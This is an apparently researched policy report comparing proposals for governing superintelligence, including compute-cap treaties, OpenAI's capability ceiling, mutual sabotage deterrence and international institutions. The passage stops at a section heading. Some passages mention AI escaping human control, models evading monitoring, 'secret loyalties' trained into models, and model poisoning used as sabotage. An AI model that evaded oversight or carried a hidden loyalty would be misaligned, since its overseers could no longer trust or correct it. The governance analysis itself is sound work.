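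Like MacAskill's threshold, the limits are based on the number of operations (FLOP) in a training run. Anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to get approval and accept monitoring. The treaty would ban training above 10^24, with special exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Owners of existing models could train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP.

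MacAskill's threshold of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher than MIRI's limit and might cover very few models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models were the most capable available. MIRI's limit would have stopped many earlier models too, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

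The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a secret run of 10^24 operations would take them two years of continuous use. But they could perform 10^22 operations in about a week, so the duty to report smaller runs would depend much more on honesty.

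Better algorithms would soon undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, it would be 81 times lower after four years, and the two-year run would take nine days. They therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable. They call this "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because enforcing a halt that limited only chips would eventually require monitoring home computers.

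### Who would enforce the halt

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that tracked chips and monitored training. The council would appoint the head of that body for a four-year term and could dismiss them. In an emergency, the head could change the limits alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

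MIRI relies mainly on these rules and a narrow remit to keep the enforcer from becoming a tyrant. The rules protect the two superpowers from each other much better than they protect anyone else. A developer in France or India wanting to train a model above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site. France and India would have no vote unless the council admitted them.

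Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not own the chips. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work.

MIRI wants the halt to be global because a partial one would not last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years before someone else did. The six-month figure now looks high, given Raschka's estimate that the best Chinese open model is about three months behind.

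### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, a non-profit, campaigns among lawmakers and the public for a ban on superintelligence. In 2023, its founder, Andrea Miotti, and Akash Wasil wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which set the threshold at 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of MIRI's later limit. In another paper that year, they proposed that a single multinational consortium build the models forbidden to everyone else.

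Miotti (2026) makes no such exception in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Persuasion in June. He argues that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition that checks its members and deters outsiders with export controls and sanctions. A few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate the supply of advanced chips, which makes a ban enforceable for now. He expects that to change as algorithms improve and chips shrink, perhaps within a few years.

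Miotti wrote again in September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), that governments should not wait for "another warning shot". The article appeared the day Altman, Amodei and Delangue addressed the Security Council. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of the risk of extinction and called for binding limits.

Miotti's main argument is that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower every government. If leaders believed this, they would have little reason to cheat. But a leader who expects to keep control of superintelligence may see it as the greatest advantage any country has ever had, and may suspect that rivals see it the same way. The treaty therefore depends on the governments most tempted to build superintelligence accepting that they could not control it.

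Miotti also points out that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is weak support for a ban, because nuclear states kept their weapons and only refrained from using them. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons despite the non-proliferation treaty. They think a single such failure with superintelligence could be fatal.

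### A pause that depends on risk

A less absolute treaty would let development continue until it looked too dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes one, called a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable, a power the institutes' existing network lacks.

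The difficulty is knowing when to pause. Britain's institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Righetti's warning that a model may pass a test for a dangerous ability without being dangerous. It might, for instance, answer questions about biology but be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Miotti and Wasil propose that the developer should have to prove safety. An ambiguous result would then favour a pause, whereas it would favour the developer if governments had to prove danger.

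A conditional treaty would also do less to limit the concentration of power, because a company that passed its audits would keep its model no matter how much of an advantage it gave the company.

### Altman and Brockman's limits

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly well-meaning AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

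According to the post, competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A shared ceiling would preserve that competition while stopping any one laboratory from getting far ahead, so in principle it addresses both dangers. But the ceiling can rise, and the proposal leaves the companies to agree on it among themselves. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) says the proposal amounts to having no limits.

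A company that slows down alone risks losing its place to a rival, and the companies have admitted that they need outside help. In June, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI if necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

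Some companies will still accept a short delay. The day of OpenAI's post, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

### Kaplan's reply on how to measure the limit

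A ceiling needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard for the model as choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would promise not to go below a certain figure until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

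Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures for pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. But he found three faults with basing a limit on loss, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes them.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower, at 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

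Developers could also deliberately worsen a model's loss without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so could comply with the limit.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

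A perplexity limit would slow AI progress but not halt it. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open models at a fixed perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open models overall. That rate comes from a period when companies could improve both stages of training. Under a limit, they would put more effort into the second stage, so the slowdown might be smaller.

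### What a halt would leave in place

A ban on new training would let those who already have AI keep it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's December figures included three unreleased models, the latest markedly more capable than its best public one. If MIRI's treaty took effect today, Anthropic could keep that model, but a newcomer that needed more than 10^24 FLOP to match it could not lawfully try. Existing models are powerful enough for this to matter. Miotti quotes a US general as saying that Anthropic's Mythos broke into almost all of America's classified systems within hours.

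Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to stop development before very dangerous models exist. They accept that if a trained model could already cause a catastrophe, or do much of the work of AI research, governments would also need more intrusive measures to control its use. The draft contains no such measures, so it protects less against concentrated power the longer governments wait to sign.

A frozen lead is still less alarming than a growing one, because other countries can build defences against AI that has stopped improving. Scher and colleagues add that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. They think this course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule than the halt. But in an earlier table, MIRI gave a halt and light regulation the same rating for lock-in. The two judgments are compatible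 if light regulation soon gives way to something worse, and MIRI expects governments to take a larger role as AI gains military importance.

The halt might also have to last for decades. If the treaty had, for illustration, a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 40% chance of surviving 30 years (0.97^30). Even a fairly stable treaty could therefore fail before researchers had made superintelligence safe.

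### Whether the plan fits China

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a treaty plan by Miotti and three co-authors, relies on national regulators that are independent enough of politics to shut down AI projects. Critics object that China has no such regulators. Its agencies answer to the Communist Party and give way when national priorities change. Local officials may protect a successful laboratory because it brings investment and prestige. During a clean-air campaign that began in 2013, local governments in two industrial provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

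This objection applies more to the plan's design than to the idea of a treaty with China. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civil nuclear sites in China, although the Chinese regulators it works with are not independent. MIRI's draft avoids part of the problem by putting American inspectors at the training sites. It would still depend on China's leaders wanting the treaty to work, and they would have less to lose by leaving once China could make its own advanced chips.

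### How the halt would end

MIRI wants the halt to be temporary. The conditions for lifting it might include years of success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders "may also wish" to require a solution to power concentration, but the draft does not require one. The halt could therefore end in a joint project much like those Bengio and MacAskill have tried to design, with the United States and China each able to veto its terms.

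## The case that a global safety authority would itself concentrate power

A halt of the kind MIRI proposes needs someone to find the world's AI chips and decide who may use them. Some critics think that whoever did this would be as dangerous as the AI. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by thedavidsj that also appeared on the online forum LessWrong, makes this case most fully. Its author is an expert on AI chip workloads who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. The essay accepts some export controls and some rules requiring sellers to check who their customers are, but it objects to strict control over the whole world's supply of compute.

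The argument is that strict control of AI chips must reach deep into private activity, because the chips serve many ordinary purposes. Whoever runs that control gains great power, which would be hard to take back, especially where democracies are weakening. The resulting danger may therefore equal or exceed the one averted. This conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps alone, because controls could be intrusive, powerful and permanent and still be worth having if they removed a large enough danger.

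### How far chip controls would reach

Monitoring AI chips would intrude on users more than monitoring uranium does, thedavidsj argues, though supporters of strict controls often compare the two. Governments already track uranium, which in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can follow it without watching anyone who uses the electricity. But an AI chip does the general-purpose work itself, so an inspector has to learn something about what the user is doing to tell a dangerous training run from a search for new drugs. The author spent many months looking for a technical way to identify only the riskiest uses and keep the rest private, and concluded that there probably is none.

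The best reply is that inspectors could monitor only large-scale computing. A training run of 10^26 operations would keep 10,000 H100 chips busy for nearly four months at full speed, and few ordinary users need that much computing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues exempts anyone with 16 or fewer such chips. That limit would affect universities, hospitals and many companies, but not households.

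This reply gets weaker as hardware improves. In May 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft announced a laptop chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, as the political scientist Stanger (2026) notes in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*. On paper that matches an H100, so an office with 17 such laptops would exceed the treaty's limit. Chipmakers may quote these speeds for cruder arithmetic than training uses, however, so the laptop chip probably falls short of an H100 in practice. The treaty's ban on research into better algorithms would help spare home computers from monitoring, but restricting what scientists may study is also a deep intrusion. The first step of the critics' argument is therefore weak against a few years of controls on giant data centres, but much stronger against a halt that lasts for decades.

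### What the controller could do

An authority that can block large computations could favour its allies. Whatever its founders intended, it might approve a training run in one country and delay a similar one elsewhere, or learn trade secrets through its inspections.

An authority that could only forbid advanced AI would have less power than one that could use it. Inspectors enforcing a halt would have no advanced AI of their own and would need member states to punish anyone who defied them. A joint project would both set the rules and own the strongest models, so the objection applies more strongly to it.

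Critics also need to say what they are comparing the authority with, because unregulated development is already concentrating power. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public and offered it to about 50 chosen partners. Stanger accepts that this may have been responsible but objects that one private firm decided alone. In June, the US government used a letter to take Anthropic's newest model offline within a day, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

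The US government has since formalised its role but made it barely more transparent. Under an executive order of 2 June, companies may give the government up to 30 days of early access to models that the National Security Agency selects through a classified process. Stanger reports that officials circulated the detailed framework to a handful of companies and will not publish it. China's internet regulator also reviews models before release, and agrees the real terms privately with a few favoured firms.

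State control of AI may grow with or without a treaty. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that the printing press spread because no political power of its time was strong enough to stop it. Modern states are far stronger, and he expects them to demand control of AI once its dangers are visible.

These examples show that refusing a global authority would not leave power widely spread, but they don't show that such an authority would be harmless. A researcher whom Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can sometimes move to another. A worldwide authority would deliberately remove those options, because a developer who could escape it would defeat its aim.

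### Whether anyone could take the power back

Thedavidsj thinks now is an especially bad time to create such controls, because leaders who are already weakening democracy could use them to make their own power permanent. The legal scholar Minow (2026), in *Reclaiming human freedom in an age of rising authoritarianism and artificial intelligence*, also sees authoritarianism rising alongside AI, as leaders weaken legal checks and suppress dissent. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) describes AI tools that can help such leaders, including city-wide face recognition, rapid removal of social media posts and crime-prediction software. These systems act on huge amounts of data with no human involved, so no official has the chance to refuse.

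*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), in the Journal of Democracy, gives a reason to doubt that authoritarian control through AI is secure. Any system that predicts who is a threat needs a threshold for acting. A low threshold leads the police to punish many harmless people, which causes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. As a result, China's rulers have swung between tightening control and abruptly loosening it.

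A government trying to identify opposition organisers faces a hard choice between missing organisers and flagging innocent people. Suppose a country of 100 million people has 10,000 organisers. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 9,000 organisers and flag about a million innocent people. If the government raised the threshold so that the system wrongly flagged only 0.1%, about 100,000 innocent people would still be flagged, and the system might miss half the organisers.

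But better AI would reduce both kinds of error, and a ruler with automated police might worry less about a backlash. The dilemma therefore describes present systems better than the far stronger ones a global authority would exist to control.

The founders could also limit the authority itself by giving it a fixed term, as Forethought proposes for a joint project, or by letting members leave. Each of these protections reduces safety somewhat. If the United States or China can easily withdraw, people need not fear that the treaty will create a permanent tyranny, but the limits on AI might not survive the first serious dispute. Preventing both from withdrawing would make the limits firmer, but it would also make the authority harder to escape.

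### Weighing one danger against the other

Deciding between the two dangers requires a comparison of changes in risk. Let a be the number of percentage points by which an authority lowers the chance of losing control of AI, and b the number by which it raises the chance of a permanent tyranny. Let k be how bad such a tyranny is relative to loss of control. The authority does more good than harm only if

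a > k × b

Suppose the chance of losing control of AI is 10% and a global authority would halve it, a reduction of 5 percentage points. If loss of control and tyranny are equally bad, the authority is a mistake once it adds more than 5 points to the chance of tyranny. If tyranny is twice as bad, the limit is 2.5 points. For someone who puts the chance of losing control at 50%, halving it is a reduction of 25 points, so they could accept five times as much added risk of tyranny.

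Thedavidsj thinks k may be above 1, because a permanent tyranny could contain enough suffering to be worse than having no future. Thedavidsj also believes that draconian controls would probably create much more risk than they removed, but offers no figures. The term b covers only the risk of tyranny that the authority itself adds, so it excludes the power that companies and governments are gathering anyway.

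Scher and colleagues accept that AI could support a police state, but consider AI that permanently disempowers humanity a "greater and more irreversible risk". Human rulers die and fall out with one another, which has ended many dictatorships. These limits may offer less protection if AI can enforce rulers' orders after they are gone.

Evidence on the size of the risk from power-seeking AI is thin. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. It also cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. So someone who shares the critics' fears about tyranny can still reasonably disagree with their conclusion.

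### Forethought's doubts about a single Western project

The most careful analysis of this kind, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024), considers a smaller merger. It asks whether combining the West's competing AGI projects into a single project closely tied to the US government would help.

A merger would end racing between Western companies, but Forethought believed the benefit might be modest, because regulation could also restrain the companies and competition gives them reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. The effect on racing with China was harder to predict. Pooling Western chips might widen the American lead and leave more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to hold the Americans back. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China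 might also find it politically difficult to pause.

A single project could also be either more or less secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder and start sooner. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

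The risk of a power grab was clearer. With no Western competitor, the project could keep its best models to itself instead of selling access to them, so fewer outside experts could discover a secret loyalty, meaning that someone had trained the AI to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. The project and the government would also become less independent of each other. A president can closely watch only so many companies, but could give a single project constant attention.

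Good rules might reduce these risks, but Forethought doubted the rules would hold, because competing companies must serve customers to survive, while a monopoly serves them only as long as its rules require it to. It asked what would concretely stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power.

The paper concluded that centralisation was "probably net bad", but stressed that this conclusion was very uncertain. It argued that a Chinese response would probably cancel most of the safety benefit, and that governments could regulate and protect several projects well enough. It also put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many colleagues' estimates. A reader who put that chance at 50% could accept the paper's whole analysis of power and still prefer a single project.

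### Why Forethought later supported an international project

In January 2026 Forethought published MacAskill's design for a joint project, which he tentatively called the most desirable feasible way to govern the arrival of superintelligence. His position is more similar to the 2024 paper's than it first appears, and he had commented on drafts of that paper.

The 2024 paper considered a project that answered to one government. In MacAskill's version, nine governments would share control, and he tries to address the question about checks and balances with a voting rule for the founders, kill switches and split model weights.

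In 2024 the alternative was several regulated companies. MacAskill keeps that comparison and adds two others, an American government project and one led by the United Nations. According to a summary of an interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Forethought explored the joint project mainly as a safer option than a purely American one, not necessarily as the ideal path.

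This reflects a disagreement about what governments will do. The 2024 paper questioned whether centralisation was inevitable, since a government can work closely with several contractors. Forethought's later paper on world government predicts that the state will take over a private AGI project anyway, in haste and without its allies. The earlier objection still stands if that prediction is wrong, but if it is right, the regulated competition that looked best in 2024 would disappear just when it mattered, and planning a shared project would be prudent.

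Some designs fall between these positions. Forethought suggested in 2024 that a central project might do only the first stage of training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several developers could remain, each needing a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Either design would put fewer powers in one place than a project that trained, owned and deployed everything.

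A national project could also have internal checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or refuse new training. Staff could raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative, and the project would prepare a plan for responding to an internal power grab. But these protections would all lie within one country and depend on Congress defending the board against a president who wanted to ignore it.

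### Open science and dispersed control

In June 2026, the computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, called the choice between safety and dispersed power a false dichotomy. They accept that nobody can enforce safeguards on a powerful model once its weights are public. They also distrust rules that are based on the claims of frontier laboratories, which know the most about the dangers but would gain from restrictions on competitors.

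One proposed answer is a set of non-profit institutions that would work at the frontier of AI on the public's behalf, with lasting support from governments, companies and philanthropists. Outside researchers could study the inner workings of models under secure conditions, and laboratories would not choose who got access or what they examined. Regulators would have expert advisers who don't work for the companies. The model weights and the most sensitive methods could stay secret.

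In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a similar case for a well-funded research commons. He argues that "safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If he is right, the calculation that favours few developers understates the risk from a single developer working in secret.

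The argument for spreading AI work across many institutions is stronger for examining models than for building them. Airlines can learn from a crash, but if a superintelligence escaped control, nobody might be able to apply the lesson. A public laboratory that trained frontier models would also be another place where an accident or theft could happen. Konwinski concedes that a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, so it might do little to reduce their lead.

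Stanger starts from republican political thought, in which people are unfree if they live under someone else's unchecked power, even when that person treats them well. She wants four protections built into AI systems. Users of dangerous capabilities would have to prove who and where they are, while everything else stayed open. Operators could prove what software their machines ran without reading what users did. Local bodies such as libraries would run their own systems, connected through shared technical standards. And people could take their data and history to another provider, just as they can keep a phone number when they change networks.

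These local systems would have limited computing power and shut down on a set date unless the community renewed them. Stanger estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost up to $1.5 billion over three years. As evidence that citizens can set rules for technology, she describes how Taiwan brought together 447 people in 2024 to discuss fraudulent deepfake advertisements. Nearly nine in ten supported making platforms detect and label AI-generated content, and disclosure rules became law within months.

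Rules for advertisements are a much easier test than rules for superintelligence. Stanger's plan would spread control over how people use AI, but a small model run by a library would not prevent an accident in a frontier laboratory. Someone must also decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to require identification, and whoever decides becomes a gatekeeper. She rejects an industry-funded standards body for the job, pointing to Facebook's Oversight Board, which Mark Zuckerberg did not consult before rewriting the company's speech rules in January 2025.

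### Deterrence by sabotage

The main proposal that needs no central authority is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival close to a decisive advantage would sabotage the rival's project. Each side would expect this, so neither would try to build superintelligence alone.

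The attacks would escalate in stages. A state might first secretly sabotage a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and as a last resort destroy data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make these stages clear to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

In principle, mutual deterrence through the threat of sabotage restrains both accident risk and power concentration. No state can gain a monopoly, no single body controls the world's chips, and racing makes little sense if success invites an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides. But it works only between states that can carry out sabotage. It gives smaller countries no say and doesn't stop a government from using AI against its own people.

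The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to show where the comparison fails. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of acting. A first strike becomes worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

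V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, for example, the prize must exceed about 12 when the strike has a 90% chance of success, and 910 when the chance is 10%. Waiting is safe because retaliation is nearly certain.

The paper argues that nobody can retaliate after losing a race to AGI. If the leader's AI obeyed the leader, the leader would dominate every field, and if it did not, the follower would suffer the disaster too. The follower would therefore have to sabotage the leader's project before it succeeded.

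Each state must therefore see the danger in time, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues is harder than the proposal acknowledges. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that deterrence requires some level of progress that outsiders can both detect and interrupt before smarter-than-human AI exists. A breakthrough in algorithms might not show up in satellite images. A state could attack too late to deter anything, or attack on a false alarm and risk starting a war over an ordinary model.

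The means of attack are also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The threat may therefore be least believable early on, when carrying it out would be safest.

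Better defences against cyberattack could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers protected their projects this way, as they have every reason to do, deterrence would rest on missiles alone. Secret sabotage is also dangerous because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

Sabotage could also cause the kind of accident it is supposed to prevent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists "model poisoning", or corrupting a model so that it misbehaves, among the possible attacks. Developers who did not notice the corruption might deploy the model. Fear of attack could also lead developers to hide their projects, leaving fewer outsiders to check them, and make developers less willing to report an incident to a rival government.

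In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would passively let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. States would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so it makes sense to prepare for these threats and keep them stable. Even people who prefer a treaty therefore have good reason to support clear warnings and remote data centres. But stable deterrence also requires rivals to see into each other's data centres, so they would have to agree on much of the inspection that a safety authority would otherwise carry out.

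## The case for several bodies with separate tasks

Governments could create several bodies with narrow tasks, some to prevent accidents and others to keep power and wealth from concentrating in a few places. A single body that approves training runs, owns the best models and divides the income can use each of these powers to strengthen the others. People would have less reason to fear inspectors who had no say over who profits from AI.

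### Why one institution may suit neither task

Safety decisions mostly concern the few states where frontier developers work, and they require engineers who can interpret test results, sometimes within days. Sharing AI's gains concerns every country, requires economists and negotiators, and can take years. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggest in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that small groups of frontier states may have to deal with urgent risks first, while broad membership matters more for long-term consensus. A small group would probably divide the benefits in its own favour, and an assembly of 190 states would be slow to assess a model's safety.

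The two tasks also need different voting rules. Suppose nine governments each send an expert to judge whether a training run is dangerous. Each expert has a 60% chance of recognising a real danger and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, and they judge independently. If any three can order a pause, the group will stop about 97% of dangerous runs and 5% of harmless ones. If a pause takes six votes, false alarms almost disappear, but about half of the dangerous runs go ahead. The low threshold suits safety because a missed danger might cause irreversible harm, while a needless pause causes delay. It would be a bad rule for dividing money, because any three governments could vote to give themselves all of it.

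The strongest reason for separation is that a dispute over money could stall a safety decision. If a pause needs the vote of a country that wants a larger share of the profits, that country can withhold its vote until the others pay. Separate bodies make this harder, though governments can still trade favours across them. Separation also removes a conflict of interest, since a body that earns money from a model has a reason to approve it.

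The tasks are difficult to separate because a single decision can affect both dangers. For example, refusing to sell a country advanced chips reduces the number of developers and also keeps that country behind.

### Four bodies for four tasks

Ho and colleagues, who include Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, list eight tasks that international bodies might perform and group them under four possible institutions.

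A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The UN's new scientific panel already does similar work. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and help countries apply them. It might also monitor compliance. States could refuse AI imports from countries the organization had not certified, much as they can close their airspace to flights from countries that fail international aviation standards.

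A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and make it available to countries that the market serves badly. Its model is Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies and charities that supplies vaccines to poor countries. An AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and large amounts of compute to work on safety, much as CERN, the European laboratory, does for particle physics.

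Each body has weaknesses. Politics could distort the Commission's findings, and standards might lag behind the technology. The Collaborative could spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. The Safety Project would need access to models that companies guard closely, and might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where the risks arise.

Ho and colleagues also match tasks to goals. They argue that safety standards make AI development safer but do not reduce geopolitical risks such as racing between states. They rely on monitoring and control of inputs such as chips to reduce those risks, and these measures might also improve safety. The Governance Organization could end up doing all of these tasks, so even their plan does not fully separate safety from the balance of power.

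The Collaborative might help with both accidents and power concentration. If a neutral coalition had strong AI of its own, falling behind in the AI race would matter less to any one state, and the coalition could use its AI to detect or resist systems that had gone wrong elsewhere. Ho and colleagues call this idea speculative. Their goals don't cover a company that dominates its government or a ruler who uses AI against the public, so the plan mainly addresses the balance of power between states.

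They are also open to combining some of the bodies. They think the Commission and the Safety Project would pair well, and that the Collaborative could absorb the Safety Project.

### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a more forceful scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The scheme borrows from the institutions that govern nuclear technology and relies on control of advanced chips to make states and companies take part.

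| Institution | What it would do | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulators | Review large training runs and releases | Accidents and misuse |
| International AI Agency | Set standards, inspect and share benefits | Accidents, and unequal access to AI |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Withhold advanced chips from states that fail inspection | Unsafe development in states with weak rules |
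| US-led allied project | Train frontier models for several countries | Racing, and domination by one company or state |

Under the domestic rules, a developer planning a training run above a compute threshold (then about 10^26 FLOP) would first tell its government. It might later have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe. Independent testers would examine the finished model, and the regulator could demand more tests or changes before allowing its release.

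The International AI Agency would check that countries applied these rules equally strictly, and might eventually send inspectors into data centres. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would also promote access to the technology, so Belfield puts safety and benefit-sharing in the same body. Getting inspection powers could take a long time, as the atomic agency's members didn't agree on its model for inspections until thirteen years after its founding.

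The Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency its leverage. Advanced chips go out of date so quickly that a country cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive. Their supply is also easier to control than that of nuclear equipment, because each sensitive nuclear product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chip production have only one to three. A few allied countries could therefore enforce the agreement.

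The allied project resembles the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which several allies shared costs under American leadership. Belfield compares the allied project with a private project and a purely national one, and ranks it first for safety and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility. Belfield reasons that several governments working together would have to share evidence and debate their plans, which makes a reckless decision by one leader less likely.

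But Belfield also expects the US government to make the final decisions. Allies could object or leave, but would probably have no vote. That is a weaker check than MacAskill's founders' rule, under which any four of the nine founders could block a major decision.

The project might eventually buy all the most advanced chips, which would reduce the number of large Western projects from "perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Belfield acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, but says rising training costs are already doing so. Suppose each developer has the illustrative 2% accident risk used earlier, and four rivals would keep one another in check. Merging them would then be safer only if the chance of irreversible abuse by the merged project were below about 6%.

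Splitting the work among four institutions does little to spread power if one government leads most of them. The United States would regulate the leading companies, run the joint project and have great influence over the chip agreement and the agency. An ally that objected to a decision in one body would face the same dominant partner in the others.

China would have even less protection. Belfield thinks rivalry and fears of espionage make an agency of American allies more likely than one that includes China. He defends the chip agreement as fairer to China than today's export controls, since a country could regain access to chips by complying. But only participants in the agency could regain access this way, and China would probably not be one.

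In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controls run by technologically advanced states, which she warns could deepen global inequality. According to one of the works, rivals cannot be expected to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

### Whether shares give influence or only income

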